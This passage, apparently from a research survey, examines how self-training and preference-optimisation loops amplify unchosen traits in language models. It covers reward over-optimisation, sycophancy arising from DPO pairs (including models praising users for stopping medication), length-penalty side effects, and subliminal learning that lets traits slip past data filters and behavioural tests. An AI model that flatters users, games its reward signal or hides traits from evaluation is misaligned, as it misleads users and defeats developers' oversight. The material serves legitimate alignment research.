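Training several different models side by side is another option. In experiments with small models over as many as 20 rounds, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that the best number of models kept rising after the tenth round. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train partly on each other's outputs. Both settle at a stable point if each round includes enough real data. But giving one model more samples picked by its own users can leave it less aligned with those users in the long run, because the change also alters the other model, whose users may want something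 different, and that model's outputs return to the first as training data.

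## Does the loop strengthen traits that nobody chose?

A model's answers have many traits that its developers never meant to score, such as length, layout and how readily they defer to the user. When a model is trained only to imitate its own outputs, such a trait usually fades or stays about as strong. It grows when the scorer gives higher scores to responses that have it, or when every round of DPO pushes the newest model further from an older one.

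A short identity shows when selection strengthens a trait. Let t(y) measure the trait in response y, and suppose that selection multiplies the probability of each response by w(y), where w averages 1 over the old policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[t] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[t] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(w, t)$$

A trait grows stronger if responses with more of it are more likely to be kept, whatever the reason. Suppose that half of a policy's answers use bold text, and that the scorer keeps 30% of those and 20% of the plain ones. Bold text then appears in 60% of the kept answers. If training reproduces the kept distribution and the scorer stays the same, the figure reaches 69% after two rounds and 77% after three. This can happen even if the scorer does not favour bold text itself. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that selecting responses for quality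 also amplifies an unwanted trait if the model's better responses tend to have it.

### Traits under repeated imitation

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) left out the scorer in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* to test the effect of repeated finetuning alone. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used a small set of examples to give each model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, or "misalignment" (here, giving harmful advice). One misaligned answer told a user to put an entire work bonus into a single technology start-up.

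In each later cycle, the latest model answered questions about practical matters such as work and health, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test questions. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in cycle 4 or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. They chose this margin to exceed the noise in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

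Most traits decayed or held steady. Larger datasets preserved a trait better but did not strengthen it, and in some runs bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on tiny details. Faith in luck grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by cycle 6.

Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents to imitate, on a small scale, pre-training on web text that other models wrote. Only 12 of 270 runs met the threshold: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment.

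They then repeated some of the chat runs that had shown growth. When they kept the first model but used new random seeds for the later cycles, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the first model too, it grew in only one of 170. The second figure exaggerates how fragile the effect is, because many of the retrained models had little of the trait to amplify. For hopelessness, two extra examples could decide whether the first model picked up much of the trait. When the repeats started from a model that already had the trait, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30, and faith in luck in none of 20.

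As a trait grew stronger, it usually ruined the model's writing. The luckiest model answered almost entirely in emojis, and hopeless models repeated the same apology. A developer would notice either problem at once. Sycophancy was the worrying exception, because sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Why continued DPO is different

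In the DPO version, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Each cycle used 40 to 160 pairs and continued training from the latest weights. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, luck and bliss grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The judge still rated most of the luck and bliss models as coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. Luck also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one.

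The trait grew little when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The exception used both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Carrying the weights over between cycles was not enough to cause growth, because continued SFT on documents produced none.

The experiment is limited as a model of an alignment loop because the newer model's response always wins, with no independent scorer to compare the two. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. In an ordinary loop, both responses come from the current policy and a scorer chooses between them, so training strengthens a trait only if it correlates with higher scores. The experiment shows that a consistent bias in the preference pairs compounds under continued DPO, but it doesn't show that ordinary loops have such a bias.

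A calculation suggests why restarting helped. DPO fits whatever reward best explains the labels. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, that reward is log(p_C/p_R), the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give a response, as Blank, Ying and colleagues note in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Here C is the latest model and R is the initial one, π₀, so the ideal policies are

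$$\text{continuing: } \pi_j \propto \pi_{j-1}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad \text{restarting: } \pi_j \propto \pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For any β below 1, both formulas amplify every difference between the latest model and the initial one, so exact training would strengthen the trait even with restarts. Real training is far from exact, since one pass over 160 pairs changes a model only slightly. Suppose a cycle can at most double the odds of superstitious advice, and the initial model gives such advice 5% of the time. With continued training, the rate could rise to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over five cycles. With restarts, it could not exceed 10%.

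If this explanation is right, restarts protect a model partly because each cycle is short. Roe and colleagues did not test the explanation, but it fits their one exception, where each cycle moved the model further.

### Sycophancy from pairs that looked neutral

Blank and colleagues found an unintended trait in a real training pipeline. Versions of Olmo 3 sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. The researchers tested this with 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, using one of 11 objections such as "Are you sure?" The models switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO and 33% after the final reinforcement learning.

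The preference data did not obviously favour giving in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one user turn, and a search of about 260,000 examples found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. A judge model found that chosen responses endorsed the user's position slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%).

The difference came from which models had written the responses. For nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gave up 13.6% of its correct answers and the smaller one 0.6%. Training on these pairs alone made Olmo more sycophantic than training on the full dataset did, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced its sycophancy rate to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of chosen and rejected models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates accounted for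 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

The swapped labels also reduced Olmo's accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%, because they taught it to imitate a much weaker model. Part of the drop came from the many answers that ran past the length limit. The rise under the original labels did not extend to every kind of objection. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already switched 97% of the time before DPO, and about as often afterwards.

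SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other losses that contrast good and bad responses did at least as much harm as DPO. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the contrast between the two writers.

Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the pairs that seemed most responsible for the rise, but filtering out 60,000 of them had little effect. A random 75,000 of the two-Qwen pairs produced nearly all of the rise. The signal was spread so thinly that no single pair looked suspicious.

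These pairs came from other models, so the result only partly applies to a self-training loop. When one policy writes both responses, only the scorer's choices can make the chosen responses more deferential than the rejected ones. Results from Tülu 3 support this distinction. Its developers used a GPT judge to choose between responses from a mixed pool of models, including their own, and DPO on those pairs lowered sycophancy from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27%.

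Self-generated pairs can still strengthen unwanted traits. Resonance's DPO pairs all came from the chemistry model itself, yet training on them made the model abandon more of its correct answers under pushback. The pairs also contrast two different models whenever a loop takes chosen responses from the current model and rejected ones from an older version, as the temporal self-rewarding method often does.

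### When the score and the quality come apart

*Reward over-optimisation* occurs when a policy's score keeps rising after its real quality has stopped improving. As training makes the policy's responses less like those the reward model learned from, the scores become less reliable, and the policy produces more of whatever the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

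$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

where α and γ depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and then falls. With the invented values α = 1 and γ = 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 150. Three exact rounds of best-of-4 with an unchanged scorer move the policy 3.2 nats and stop short of the peak. A fourth brings the total to 4.5 nats, past it. Rafailov and others found a similar pattern for DPO in 2024.

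Length and formatting are the easiest side effects to measure. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) ran one round of DPO on a model's own responses. They took five responses to each of 60,000 prompts and paired the one a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. This table gives averages for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the MT-Bench questions. Each bold phrase needs two markers, one at each end.

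| Scorer for the pairs | Length in characters | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 1,323 | 14.8 |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 1,538 | 21.2 |
| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | 1,612 | 18.6 |
| INF, 70 billion parameters | 1,669 | 19.8 |

FsfairX is known to favour longer responses. On a benchmark of labelled pairs, it picked the better response 95% of the time when that response was longer and 78% of the time when it was shorter. GRM was almost equally accurate in both cases (90% and 89%), yet training on its choices still made answers 16% longer. High accuracy on the benchmark did not prevent this, since the largest reward model was the most accurate and also lengthened answers the most.

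Gemma's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 48% to between 55% and 59%, depending on the reward model, so some of the added text was useful. The training seemed to help, with longer answers as a side effect.

### Correcting one bias can create another

The simplest correction is to subtract a length penalty from every score. With a penalty of 0.001 points per character, training on GRM's choices gave answers of 1,194 characters, shorter than before DPO. The length-corrected win rate rose by about 3 points, but the ordinary win rate fell from 57% to 50%, and exclamation marks became more common, at 0.66 per answer instead of 0.50.

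Shinoda and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. They find the neurons in the reward model whose activity most closely follows length, bold text and three other surface features, and hold these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at typical values. This mostly avoided the penalty's side effects, but it also changed answers much less, shortening them by only 27 characters with GRM and not at all with FsfairX.

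Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a more serious side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO with no length penalty, a moderate one and a stronger one, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
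| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the levels of the original model, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty did not lower multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take extra words, and that reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

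They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect such a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on which responses the newly trained policy produces. Developers can detect a substitution by comparing policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both true quality and the other traits that might have changed. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind. The corrections may have worked, but nobody has shown that they did no harm elsewhere.

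### Refreshing, restarting and merging

If over-optimisation comes from an outdated reward model, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on new comparisons each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter model. In place of human raters, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled fresh responses to 1,000 prompts per round, and a much smaller reward model was trained on those labels.

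Refreshing the small reward model reduced over-optimisation from round to round, as it came closer to the large one. Training it on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, which supports Meta's decision to pool its comparisons for Llama 3. But the gains slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every setup tested. The simulated raters also had consistent preferences of their own, and any bias in those preferences would pass into every new reward model, because refreshing only brings the reward model closer to the raters.

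Wolf and colleagues also compared starting each round's policy from the latest weights, from the original SFT model, and from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights. Restarting from the SFT model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. With the other two starting points, the policy often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. This agrees with the DPO experiments on seeded traits, where restarts prevented most of the traits' growth.

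Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, try to keep the progress and limit the accumulated errors. Instead of taking the latest policy as the next reference model, their method averages the weights of the policies from every round so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\theta_t, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

It freezes the old policies and learns only the shares α, setting them so that the merged model favours the chosen responses in the preference data. An extra term keeps the shares spread out, because otherwise nearly all the weight goes to a single policy.

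They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on its own responses. A reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers reversed some labels at random to imitate mistakes. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the results with the SFT model's answers:

| Reversed labels | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Latest policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
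| None | Merged policies | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Merged policies | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Latest policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Merged policies | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

With clean labels, ordinary DPO kept improving through the third round. When 10% or 30% of the labels were reversed, it peaked in the second round and then declined. Using the merged reference model prevented this decline. A plain average also prevented it when 10% of the labels were reversed, but reached only 63.7%. The result fits the stability conditions that Chen, He and colleagues derived, which are easier to meet when the reference model follows the policy less closely. When half or more of the labels were wrong, merging did not produce steady improvement either.

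However, the errors in this experiment were random, and random errors partly cancel across rounds. A scorer that always prefers flattery makes the same error every time, so every policy being merged would lean toward flattery. Fu and Xue measured win rates and reward, not individual traits, so it is still unclear whether merging limits this kind of drift.

### How a trait can escape filters and tests

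After a restart, only the data carry a trait forward, so a developer might hope to remove it by filtering them. Work on *subliminal learning* shows that this can fail. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who gave the effect its name, found that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

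1. A system prompt gives a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. A "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, trains on what is left.
5. A control student trains on sequences from the original model without the prompt.

If the first student names owls as its favourite animal more often than the control does, the numbers must have carried the preference.

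A first-order calculation shows how a shared origin makes this possible. Let g(y) = ∇log π₀(y | x) be the direction in weight space that makes text y more probable under the original model. Suppose the teacher differs from that model by a small change in weights, Δ. After one small training step, the student and the control differ by a vector in the direction Cov(g)Δ, where the covariance covers only text that passes the filter. The overlap between that vector and the teacher's own change is

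$$\Delta^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g)\,\Delta \;\approx\; \mathrm{Var}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right) \;\ge\; 0$$

The overlap disappears only if the teacher's change multiplies the probability of every surviving text by the same factor. Removing all mention of owls doesn't make the factor the same for every text. The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher took, compared with the control, though the calculation doesn't guarantee that it will pick up the love of owls.

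A loop that restarts from one base model in each round meets this condition by design. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) tested how long a trait lasts in such a loop. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls. Each copy produced 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences containing only digits and punctuation. They repeated this for ten generations.

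The three initial teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions that asked them to choose an animal, and the original model never did. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation, then by roughly a tenth of its value each generation, reaching 21.1% after ten. Two of the three teachers were chosen partly because much of their output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. Still, the preference survived ten generations, even though each one started from a fresh model and trained on filtered output. Because the preference weakened steadily, subliminal learning explains how a trait can persist in a loop better than how it could grow.

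The effect may also depend on how developers train the student. These experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that LoRA causes the effect, which disappeared in its experiments when all the weights were trained. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the strongest transfer between copies of one model, but some transfer persisted even between models with different initial weights, different orders of training data, or both.

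Testing the model's behaviour directly is a better safeguard than inspecting its data, but a test under one system prompt could miss a trait that the model shows under another. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt that they had used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Their internal activations were still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers on every question. Adding one such model's average shift to the original model's activations made the original model mention owls, even without the system prompt.

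A test for one trait can also miss changes in related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models a preference for one of 30 colours and found that student models often became more likely to name related colours too. The length-penalty experiment also shows the need for a broad set of tests. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers. For developers who train continually, Roe and colleagues recommend watching for undesirable traits that are likely to please raters, such as exaggerated cheerfulness and excessive hedging.

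The choice of baseline also affects whether a developer notices a change. Suppose a trait gains 5 points per round and the developer allows increases of up to 10 points. If each model is compared only with its predecessor, the increase will always be within the limit, even though the trait gains 20 points in four rounds. If each model is compared with the one from before the loop, the increase will exceed the limit in the third round, when it reaches 15 points.
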